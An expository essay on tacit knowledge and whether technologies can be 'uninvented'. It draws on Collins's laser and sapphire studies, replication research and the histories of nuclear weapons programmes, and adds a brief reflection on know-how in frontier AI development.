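# Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of dangerous technologies

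## Tacit knowledge and what it means to uninvent a technology

A technology is uninvented when so much of the know-how behind it is lost that anyone who wanted it back would have to develop it again rather than copy it from surviving records. The conventional wisdom is that this could never happen to nuclear weapons. One group of prominent American defense scholars likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." On this view, the danger would remain even if governments dismantled every warhead, because the knowledge would survive and any state with the right materials could build the weapons again.

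The sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi disagreed. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that some of what it takes to make a nuclear weapon is held by the people who make it and can disappear with them. In a book chapter, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), they quoted the line about fire and traced it to the assumption that science, and the technology that rests on it, is impersonal, public and cumulative. Knowledge of that sort does not depend on who holds it, and once enough people have printed and stored it, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. If a bomb-maker needed only such knowledge, the conventional wisdom would be right, since much of the relevant physics and engineering has been published, officially or unofficially, over half a century and can no longer be withdrawn. MacKenzie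 and Spinardi doubted that such knowledge was enough.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have set out in words, symbols, diagrams or code, so that others can store and copy it without meeting them. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People pass it on through practice and contact. Know-how is all the knowledge, explicit and tacit, needed to make a thing work.

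The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most adults can do it but hardly any can explain how, and they teach their children by showing them and letting them practice. The philosopher Charles Lowney points out in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011) that Polanyi also gave a scientific formula for how a cyclist keeps balance. The formula is little help to a child learning to ride, which shows that someone can describe a skill accurately without teaching it.

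In an article for physicists, Polanyi explained why it is so hard to put what we know into words. We can say what we are attending to, but we are unsure, or even ignorant, of the things we rely on while we do so. A cyclist, for example, watches the road and relies on the feel of the handlebars, and is likely to ride off the road if he starts to study the handlebars instead.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

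Harry Collins, a sociologist whose studies of laboratories gave MacKenzie and Spinardi much of their framework, came to think that he had been using "tacit knowledge" to mean three different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separated them by what stops people from putting the knowledge into words.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but experts leave it out because they do not realize that newcomers need it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. People react too slowly to ride by following written rules, but a scientist can still work out what the body is doing, and an engineer can build a machine that does it. Collins gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly in the weaker gravity and a rider might have time to follow instructions. Collective tacit knowledge belongs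 to a community, and people acquire it by living or working among those who have it. It includes the sense of what counts as acceptable work, or of the right thing to do in a situation that no rule covers.

Collins replied to his critics in the same issue of the Polanyi Society journal, explaining which of these kinds of knowledge people can codify, that is, turn into documents, code or procedures. He said they can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee," though he allowed that some genius might one day explain it. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but only people who share a taste in bread can judge how far a loaf may vary and still be good.

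Collins aimed this argument largely at artificial intelligence, and language models have since complicated it. They learned to converse fluently from text, without anyone stating the rules of conversation. This counts against the idea that only a member of a human community can have such an ability, but not against the narrower claim that nobody can write the ability out as a set of instructions.

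The division matters for uninvention because the remedies for losing each kind of knowledge differ. A patient interviewer could record relational knowledge before the experts retire. Somatic skill is suited to black-boxing, which means building it into a machine or program that people without the skill can buy and use. Collective knowledge lasts only as long as the community that holds it. But the same piece of work usually involves all three, and Collins adds that they feel alike to the person who has them, so it may be unclear which kind a laboratory will lose when its staff leave.

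Collins also counts deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge, since a newcomer cannot tell whether information was withheld or nobody thought to mention it. This classification suits his question of how knowledge spreads, but not the question of how it is lost, because a secret is explicit knowledge that someone chooses to withhold. It exists as a drawing or a file, so a spy can steal it, a clerk can release it by mistake, and it can sit in a safe long after its author has died. Tacit knowledge is not in the documents, so stealing or declassifying all of them would make it no easier to acquire.

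### Not worth writing down?

A decade before Collins made these distinctions, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complained in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that their fellow economists used "tacit" far too freely. Much of their argument depends on the codebook, their name for the authorized dictionary or set of rules that members of a group use to understand its documents.

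The management scholar Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, describes how the economists sorted knowledge into three kinds. The first is knowledge a group has already articulated and recorded. The second is knowledge nobody could articulate, which the economists set aside as "not very interesting." The third is knowledge that people could put into words but apparently have not, and the economists thought observers often misidentified it. A team of researchers may know its codebook so well that nobody opens it any more, and a visitor who sees no manual in use may wrongly report that the team runs on tacit knowledge. In the economists' view, many studies that found a crucial role for tacit knowledge had relied on "an overly casual observational test."

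Where there really is no manual, they explained its absence by costs and benefits. Somebody has to develop the concepts and vocabulary, settle disagreements, write the codebook and keep it consistent as people add to it. Keeping it consistent can be very hard in a new field, where the contents have not settled. People will do this work when the benefits outweigh the costs, so on this account "tacit" often means only that nobody has yet found the knowledge worth writing down.

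Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that discussions of codification have to separate knowledge about the world from skill in doing things. They thought people could rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character, and they denied that codification is always progress. Kimble gives an example of what can be lost. In its early attempts to manage its employees' knowledge, Xerox concentrated on how the company thought the work should go and ignored what people had learned by doing it, which later turned out to be vital.

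This dispute matters less for uninvention than it first appears to, because unwritten knowledge is lost when its holders die, whether or not they could have written it down. The economists' point does matter for preventing such losses. If cost is the only obstacle, a government or company that fears a loss can pay to have the knowledge recorded while the people who have it are still around and willing to talk. There is probably no general answer to how often cost is the only obstacle. Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The "codification debate" revisited*, judged that the economists had reached an impasse and proposed resolving it by asking which type of tacit knowledge was at stake, much as Collins would do three years later.

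### The uninvention hypothesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making the technology takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge decays when people stop practicing it, and dies out if they train no successors.
3. Documents and surviving specimens cannot take its place.
4. So after a long enough hiatus, anyone who wants the technology has to reinvent it.

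MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a hiatus of something like two generations. They took no position on whether such a break was likely or desirable, and they did not claim that the loss would be permanent. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of flint knapping, which had died out in industrial societies, and future physicists could recover bomb-making in the same way. But the archaeologists had no adequate instructions, so they had to rediscover the skill themselves, and they cannot be sure that they strike the stone as their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why rediscovering a tacit skill should be easier than discovering it originally.

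They then qualified this in three ways, each of which weakens a different part of the argument. First, people who come later know that the task can be done and roughly how hard it is, which the pioneers did not. This feasibility knowledge should make reinvention easier than invention, even if the skills are just as hard to acquire. Second, workers in civilian nuclear power and non-nuclear weapons have skills that overlap with those of bomb-makers, so some of the tacit knowledge could survive the closure of every weapons laboratory, even if the second premise implies otherwise. Third, there may be simpler routes to a crude but workable weapon, which would need less of the lost skill. They were firmer about black-boxing, and read the history of Iraq's nuclear program as evidence that off-the-shelf equipment does not remove the need for tacit knowledge.

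The hypothesis also covers unintended losses. If a state keeps its arsenal but stops testing, its designers can no longer check their judgment against a real explosion, and junior designers cannot acquire that judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it quite plausible that this sort of accidental uninvention could happen, with much of the current tacit knowledge lost.

### How anyone can tell

Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they have to infer it. Some ask experts how they work and look for judgment that follows no stated rule. MacKenzie and Spinardi did this in interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Such interviews can establish that experts work without consulting a rule, but not that no rule exists, since there may be a written manual they don't use. MacKenzie and Spinardi also advised caution about the designers'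 testimony, because some of it had served a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and because an elite whose occupation is under threat has every reason to describe its judgment as irreplaceable. The same caution applies to testimony from any profession that somebody proposes to replace.

Other researchers study attempts by capable people to copy a technology from documents. If the documents contain everything, a team with the right materials and suitable general training should succeed easily, and its product should match the original. If they don't, the team will have to repeat much of the original work and may end up with something slightly different. Collins's study of laser builders and the history of the early Soviet bomb program both provide evidence of this kind. But copying can also go badly because somebody withheld a page, or because the team lacked money, staff or raw materials.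 A failure is good evidence of missing tacit knowledge only to the extent that researchers have ruled out these explanations, which historical cases seldom allow. Success can mislead too, since a team that manages with documents alone may have brought the missing skill from a related trade.

### Four abilities

To say that a country or a company "has" a technology can mean that its people can use it, maintain it, copy it, or make its next version. People can have one of these abilities without the next. Many cyclists cannot straighten a buckled wheel, a good mechanic may never have built a frame, and a builder who has made the same frame for thirty years may not know how to design a lighter one.

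A group can lose one of these abilities and keep the rest. After a nuclear test ban, a state's armed forces can still use its weapons, and its technicians can still inspect them and replace worn parts. Maintenance becomes more like copying, though, once the old suppliers have closed and new people have to make the parts from slightly different material. Designing new weapons depends much more on people who have seen earlier designs succeed and fail. Uninvention in the strict sense means losing the ability to copy, so a state that can still build its old design but no longer a better one has stagnated without uninventing the weapon.

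In artificial intelligence, the gap between being able to use a system and being able to make the next one is unusually wide. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and suitable computers and software can run the model, so the ability to use it can be passed on as easily as a secret. The ability to make the next model may depend on things the developers never wrote down. The extent of that dependence determines whether unwritten know-how entrenches the incumbent team, the people who now build and run these systems, or whether they can hand it over. If the dependence is deep, a company or public body that took over from them would have a working model but no quick way to improve on it. If most of what they know is relational in Collins's sense, a successor could learn it by asking, given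 time and the cooperation of the people it was replacing.

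## Two laboratory studies: the TEA laser and the sapphire measurement

Two of Collins's studies examine capable scientists trying to copy a technique that others had mastered. The techniques were building a TEA laser and taking a measurement on a sapphire crystal. In both cases the people with the skill were still working and received visitors, so Collins could compare what other scientists managed by reading with what they managed after contact with those people.

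### Building a TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. But electricity tends to jump through dense gas as an arc, and a laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defense laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it. The laboratory first ran the device early in 1968 but kept it classified for two years. When it announced the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser, early in 1970, nobody else had got past a pressure of about half an atmosphere.

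*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that by the summer of 1971 had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each one who else was doing the work, and a questionnaire to every physics department in the country turned up no others. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

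None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory except the Canadian originator had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or moves of staff. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody went to work at the source laboratory for a time. He twice heard of people who had tried to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

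The laser suited this kind of study because anyone could tell whether it worked by checking whether it made its target smoke. In an interview published as *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins called the finding "a very clean result", because the people whose lasers worked had spent time with others whose lasers worked, and the people whose lasers failed had not. The original paper describes a messier pattern, in which scientists often visited a successful laboratory, went home, failed, and had to visit or telephone again. Contact therefore seems to have been necessary for these laboratories, but one visit was often not enough.

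### The length of a lead

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the clearest example of what the visitors had picked up. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it in a burst. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so people working from one naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. The long lead had a high inductance, which means that it resisted sudden changes in current, and the laser would not work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as their hosts had done.

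Once somebody knew that the length mattered, they could tell others in one sentence. Before then, an interviewer who asked the builders to describe everything they did could easily have missed it. The builders had a poor grasp of why their lasers worked. One developer told Collins that he had four theories that contradicted each other.

For the same reason, contact could pass on mistakes. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that by talking to each other the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, about the full price of an expensive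 TEA laser.

### Twenty years of doubt about sapphire

The second study concerned quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. An object with a higher Q rings longer after a blow and has a purer tone. The small sapphire cylinders in the study vibrate about 40,000 times a second. Such a cylinder takes around 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude if its Q is 4×10⁸, but less than five minutes if its Q is 5×10⁷. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q so that the mirrors' own vibrations would not mask the signal.

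For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 4×10⁸ in sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5×10⁷. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up.

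*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows the attempt at Glasgow. The experimenters hung a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing, and measured how fast the vibration died away. Energy leaking into the thread, the clamp above it or the remaining air made the crystal look worse than it was, so the skill lay in preventing leaks.

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different suspensions, but never measured a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he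 had told them. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal and worked with them for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West, and then got a similar result with an American-grown crystal. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

By then the group had replaced steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk that Checkhov supplied, shortened the thread, and learned to adjust the clamp repeatedly by tiny amounts. They had also changed the grease on the thread, which became the famous part of the story. In the version given by the *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014), Western physicists struggled for years with various lubricants before they realized that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear.

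Collins's account makes the use of grease less mysterious. The Russians' book, available in English since 1985, had recommended a fatty film and named pork fat as an example. Checkhov showed the group two methods, one using skin grease and another for which they used ordinary lard. They could not learn from the book how much to use. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. An experienced experimenter judged the amount by the faint band it left on the crystal.

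### Five kinds of knowledge that contact can pass on

From this case Collins drew up a list of what one experimenter can learn by visiting another.

1. Concealed knowledge is what the expert leaves out, either to protect the tricks of the trade or because a journal has no room for it. Checkhov did his trial runs in a rougher vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. A published paper would be unlikely to mention the trial runs. Collins thought this might equally be a case of mismatched salience.
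2. Mismatched salience arises when the expert does not realize that the newcomer needs to hear something, and the newcomer does not know to ask. Checkhov used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russian book had a drawing of a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic.
3. Ostensive knowledge is what people can show by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel, but cannot convey in words or pictures. The right amount of grease is an example.
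4. Unrecognized knowledge is an important habit that the expert has never noticed, and that a visitor picks up without noticing either. In the working paper that preceded the article, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins gave the example of Stradivari's varnish, which the violin-maker's apprentices learned to use centuries before anyone understood why it mattered. The raised capacitor probably belongs here too.
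5. Uncognizable knowledge is an ability that people have without knowing how they do it, and perhaps without any prospect of finding out, like forming acceptable sentences in their native language.

Collins found no uncognizable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of physics. In his 2010 classification he put the other four kinds under relational knowledge. By his later account, then, somebody could eventually have written down what the Glasgow physicists needed from Checkhov.

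### How a craft becomes routine

Collins also described four ways a difficult procedure becomes ordinary. An expert can meet another person, and what was obvious only to the expert becomes obvious to both. The science can advance, so that experts come to recognize what they have been doing and can explain it to strangers. The skill can spread by contact through a whole community while remaining tacit, so that many people have it but nobody can explain it. Lastly, somebody can black-box the skill in a turnkey device.

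Manufacturers began turning the TEA laser into a ready-made product almost at once. Two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of it, but when Collins published his study they had sold only one to a British laboratory, which had failed to build its own. Along with the rights, the inventors gave the firms engineering drawings and continuing advice, so developing the product still depended on contact with people who had the skill.

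The routes protect against uninvention in different ways. A good explanation or a reliable machine can outlast the people who produced it. A skill that has spread to many laboratories but is still tacit can survive if even one of them stays open, but not if they all close.

### Trust, and knowing how long to keep trying

The Glasgow group came back from Moscow in 1998 convinced that the Russian results were right, although they had not seen a high-Q measurement. They had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Back in Glasgow, Checkhov correctly predicted whether changes to the apparatus would improve or worsen the reading. The group stayed confident through months of failure, even after learning that he had given them the wrong crystal. Collins remarks that such an excuse would almost count as disproof if the claim were about a paranormal effect.

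This trust mattered because it determined how long the group would persist. Before Checkhov's visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the group was tempted to accept it as the answer. Checkhov would go on for days. The group's leader said that the main thing they learned was patience. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers similarly told Collins that lining up the laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it worked unless they already knew it could.

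Collins therefore proposed that scientific papers report how hard the work was, including how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a new measurement takes now. This would record the feasibility knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to make reinvention easier. But such knowledge helps only if the people who inherit it believe it. Western physicists had the Moscow sapphire figures in print for years, and some did not trust them. It is hard to imagine the same doubt about the bomb, but it could easily arise about a subtler technique known only from old reports.

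### Were the failures due to tacit knowledge?

Collins claimed only that missing tacit knowledge explained at least some of the delay over sapphire. Secrecy could also explain some of it, and there was plenty of secrecy around the TEA laser. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." British university scientists, who saw each other as rivals, would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A visitor who succeeded where a reader of the published work had failed may have seen what his hosts were hiding. But secrecy cannot explain everything, since nobody can hide a detail he has not noticed. One British group built what they took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not work out why it failed, and gave up.

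Poor reports are harder to rule out. Scientists wrote the early articles on the TEA laser mainly to claim priority, and some readers found them more misleading than helpful. In 2021 Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information, but this fits only the later articles. One of these gave scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know the outcome when he published his study. In a later summary, quoted by the blog Commoncog, he includes papers this detailed among those that were not enough.

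Better evidence on this point comes from psychology, where many researchers now publish their methods in full so that others can repeat them. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded attempts to repeat well-known studies, interviewing all the lead researchers and observing six of the projects. These researchers had expected to follow the original procedure step by step, but many found they had to consult the original authors. One praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have reproduced the analysis without talking to its authors. Even new protocols, written for many laboratories to follow, sometimes needed a video call to explain them.

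Much of the missing knowledge in these cases was easy to supply, because the author knew the answer and gave it when asked. Other parts took practice. One research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, and she did it by copying her supervisor. A successor with access to the original team could get the first kind of knowledge in an afternoon, but would need to work alongside them to get the second.

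Lack of effort is another possibility, but in the sapphire case it is hard to separate from lack of skill, because knowing how much effort to make was part of the skill. The figure of twenty years also overstates the obstacle. The Moscow results had been available for that long, but Collins writes only of "some years of effort" to repeat them. Checkhov also brought materials as well as know-how. The success with an American-grown crystal shows that the result did not depend on Russian sapphire, but the silk thread may have made a real difference, and it could have been sent by mail.

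### When nobody knows whether the original worked

All of these explanations assume there was something real to copy. With the laser, the smoke showed that it worked. With sapphire, most mistakes make the Q look too low, so a high reading was unlikely to be an accident. Psychologists often have no such check. When a replication fails, the new team may have lacked some skill, the participants may have changed since the original study, or the original result may have been a fluke. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress: scientists cannot tell whether an experiment was done properly until they know the right result, and they cannot know the right result until somebody does the experiment properly. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, saw a tension between this regress and Collins's appeal to missing tacit knowledge,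 which assumes a real result that skilled people can reproduce.

The Dutch teams tried to avoid the problem by agreeing in advance what would count as success. This helped, but members of one large project still disagreed afterwards about whether they had replicated the original study. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that failed replications rarely led anyone to decide whether the effect existed. One researcher was sure the effect was real and that his team could not show it in the laboratory.

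This means tacit knowledge can serve as an excuse for failed replications. Nature cites a warning from the biologist Mina Bissell that the drive to replicate findings could unfairly discredit work that depends on skills best learned in person. The blog Replication Index objects that psychologists readily blame failed replications on subtle differences in procedure but do not judge the original studies by the same standard. Both can be right about different studies. Blaming a failure on missing skill is convincing when there is independent proof that the technique works, as there was for the laser, but much less convincing when the only proof is the word of those who claim the skill.

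### Managing without a visit

A few groups succeeded, or nearly did, on their own. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow result, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian sapphire measurements, using tungsten wire. Collins noted that a British defense laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading about it. These were expert groups already working on closely related problems, and working without the originators' tacit knowledge seems to have delayed them by months or years. The devices were also small enough to fit on a laboratory bench.

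## Building the first atomic bomb, and copying it

The atomic bomb is a harder test than the laser of how far a capable group can get without the originators' help, because building one takes thousands of people and a new industry. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi examine how much work remained once physicists understood how a bomb would function, and then how later teams fared when they tried to repeat that work.

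### Room for 43 people

The United States designed its bomb at Los Alamos, a wartime Manhattan Project laboratory in New Mexico. Many physicists expected the laboratory's share of the work to be small, because other sites would do the huge industrial job of producing the fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium whose atoms split in the explosion. The theorist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because it would be "easy and obvious" to put a bomb together once the material arrived.

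In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for the laboratory, with room for 43 people: six theorists with six assistants, twelve experimenters with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plans only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

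The physicists were mostly right about the physics, but they underestimated the work of building a bomb. Robert Serber's lectures to the first recruits in April 1943 already contained the essential idea. For the simpler of their two designs, which fired one piece of material into another, they had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military. No existing gun would do, and the laboratory ended up designing and testing most of it. Then, in the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and that the gun would not work with it. They gave up the plutonium gun in July, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to compress the material. It required work in fluid dynamics, metallurgy, high-precision explosives and fast electronics, and the laboratory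 changed from something like a big physics department into a large organization of specialists with narrow tasks.

Some newcomers brought skills more than information. Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. The theorists' early work on implosion was "too formal and mathematical," and they reportedly got most of their physical intuition about it from talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids. Dennis adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that American experimenters of that generation had commonly built amateur radios, so they could already solder, read a circuit diagram and diagnose a faulty vacuum tube.

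Still, the growth from 43 people to 3,000 reflects how much work the planners had missed, and only part of that work produced tacit knowledge. For example, once somebody had measured how reactor plutonium behaved, anyone could publish the result. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physicists might merely have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but called this conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been studying that question. The later programs are better evidence, since their staff could start from facts that Los Alamos had already established.

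### Copying from papers and from memory

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the chronology below, which is current to the mid-1990s. "Contact" means significant personal contact with people from an earlier successful weapons design team.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Contact | Began by trying to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No | No |
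| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No | No evidence that it did |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No | No |
| Israel | about 1957? | No known test; weapon about 1968? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | No test; weapon in 1979 | None | Unclear | Unclear |
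| Pakistan | about 1974? | None yet | None | Unclear | Reportedly |

The Soviet team had documents from Los Alamos but nobody who had worked there. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received it in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Despite Stalin's backing, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By Khariton's account, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, and the Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The engineering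 was the hardest part, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in a general who was an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

Khariton's testimony warrants some caution, because a Soviet bomb designer had an obvious reason to play down what he owed to spies. Even if the stolen papers had contained everything, his team would still have had to check the figures, which might have been wrong or planted. But checking does not explain why the engineering was so difficult.

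More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and although their agreement with the Americans required them to leave written records behind, Fuchs had taken some with him. The veterans helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work." They could list the components and explain the principle clearly, but between them they had not worked on every aspect of the bomb, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium was "sketchy." Like Manley's plans, theirs underestimated the staff needed. In November 1944 they had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone.

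The British bomb took five years and differed from the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi are only partly convincing when they treat the difference as a failure to duplicate the original. William Penney, who led the project, first changed the design in 1950 because he feared an accident while the crew assembled the weapon in flight. This safety decision is poor evidence that his team could not have built the original. Some of the repeated work also had nothing to do with tacit knowledge, since the British had to redo experiments whose numerical results were in files at Los Alamos.

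The British took about a year longer than the Soviets to finish, though they should have been faster if contact mattered as much as it did for the laser builders. But they also had less money for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff to them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of contact. The better evidence is that both teams knew in detail what they were trying to make but still had to work out for themselves how to make much of it.

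France and China built their bombs without help from anyone who had designed one. The French project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and about three times as many two years later. China's program took roughly nine years and involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. The Soviet Union had promised China a prototype bomb but never delivered it. Soviet weapons designers did come to advise the Chinese, who remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak." When the designers went home in 1960, they left behind some shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese were able to read.

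But "no contact" is true of these cases only in a narrow sense. French scientists had helped to produce fissile material for the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found the same pattern in almost every successful nuclear state. These countries hardly ever recruited foreigners for important work. Instead, they sent some of their own scientists to foreign nuclear laboratories, often as part of a civilian energy program, and brought them home to train others. Weapons programs may therefore have gained tacit knowledge from people who never worked on a weapon.

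### Failure with every document to hand

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its core was about forty people from Berkeley, and few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon before. The laboratory did not have to produce its own fissile material, and staff with security clearance could see everything Los Alamos had written down. But the two laboratories were on bad terms, and their staff seldom found it easy to work together in person.

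Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower, and photographers from Los Alamos arrived before Livermore's staff could pull the tower down with a jeep. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

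Dennis calls Livermore's failure an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without tacit knowledge. But Livermore was deliberately trying to invent something different from what Los Alamos had built, using a new material, so its failure is weaker evidence about how hard it is to copy a weapon. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that this counts against a strong version of their view. One likely reason they succeeded is that these countries spent years preparing for a single test that had to work, while Livermore could draw on the national stock of material and try again within days.

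Pakistan's program comes closer to a clean test of whether having a design is enough to copy a bomb. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he judges that the uranium did little to speed up the program. If both reports are accurate, Pakistan had the plans and some of the material but still lacked the skill. However, almost everything about this case comes from unnamed officials and the press, so it is weak evidence.

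### Iraq buys the equipment

By the 1980s a government could buy much of what Los Alamos had to invent, including fast computers, specialized furnaces and instruments for studying explosions. Black-boxing, or building expertise into standard equipment, can remove the need for a skill altogether. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories with a "golden hands" technician and is now done with a standard machine. The question is whether bomb-making had changed in the same way.

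MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq as their test case because international inspectors examined its program in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis had searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs. They had a fairly large technical workforce and bought equipment from companies in at least seven countries, although Western governments intercepted some of the purchases. The program seems to have started in the mid-1970s, but by 1991 it had produced neither enough fissile material nor a final design. It had at least five designs on paper, each better than the last, but an American weapons designer considered them all "primitive." MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that purchased machines had not replaced skilled people, and they quoted a source who called the lack of such people the program's "nuclear Achilles heel."

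There are other explanations. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, which left the program with the harder task of enriching uranium. Iraq also seems to have wanted a weapon small enough for a missile, which is harder to build than the heavy bombs other countries began with.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts most of the blame for failed weapons projects on governments. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* argues that at least half of the projects begun since 1970 failed outright because rulers in many developing countries undermined the professionalism of their own scientists. Its chapter on Iraq describes an intense effort that lasted ten years and cost a billion dollars. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that this effort was nevertheless "a debacle," in which scientists and engineers never felt secure in their jobs. He contrasts Iraq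 with China, where, according to a review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a gifted organizer named Nie Rongzhen had the freedom to run the program well.

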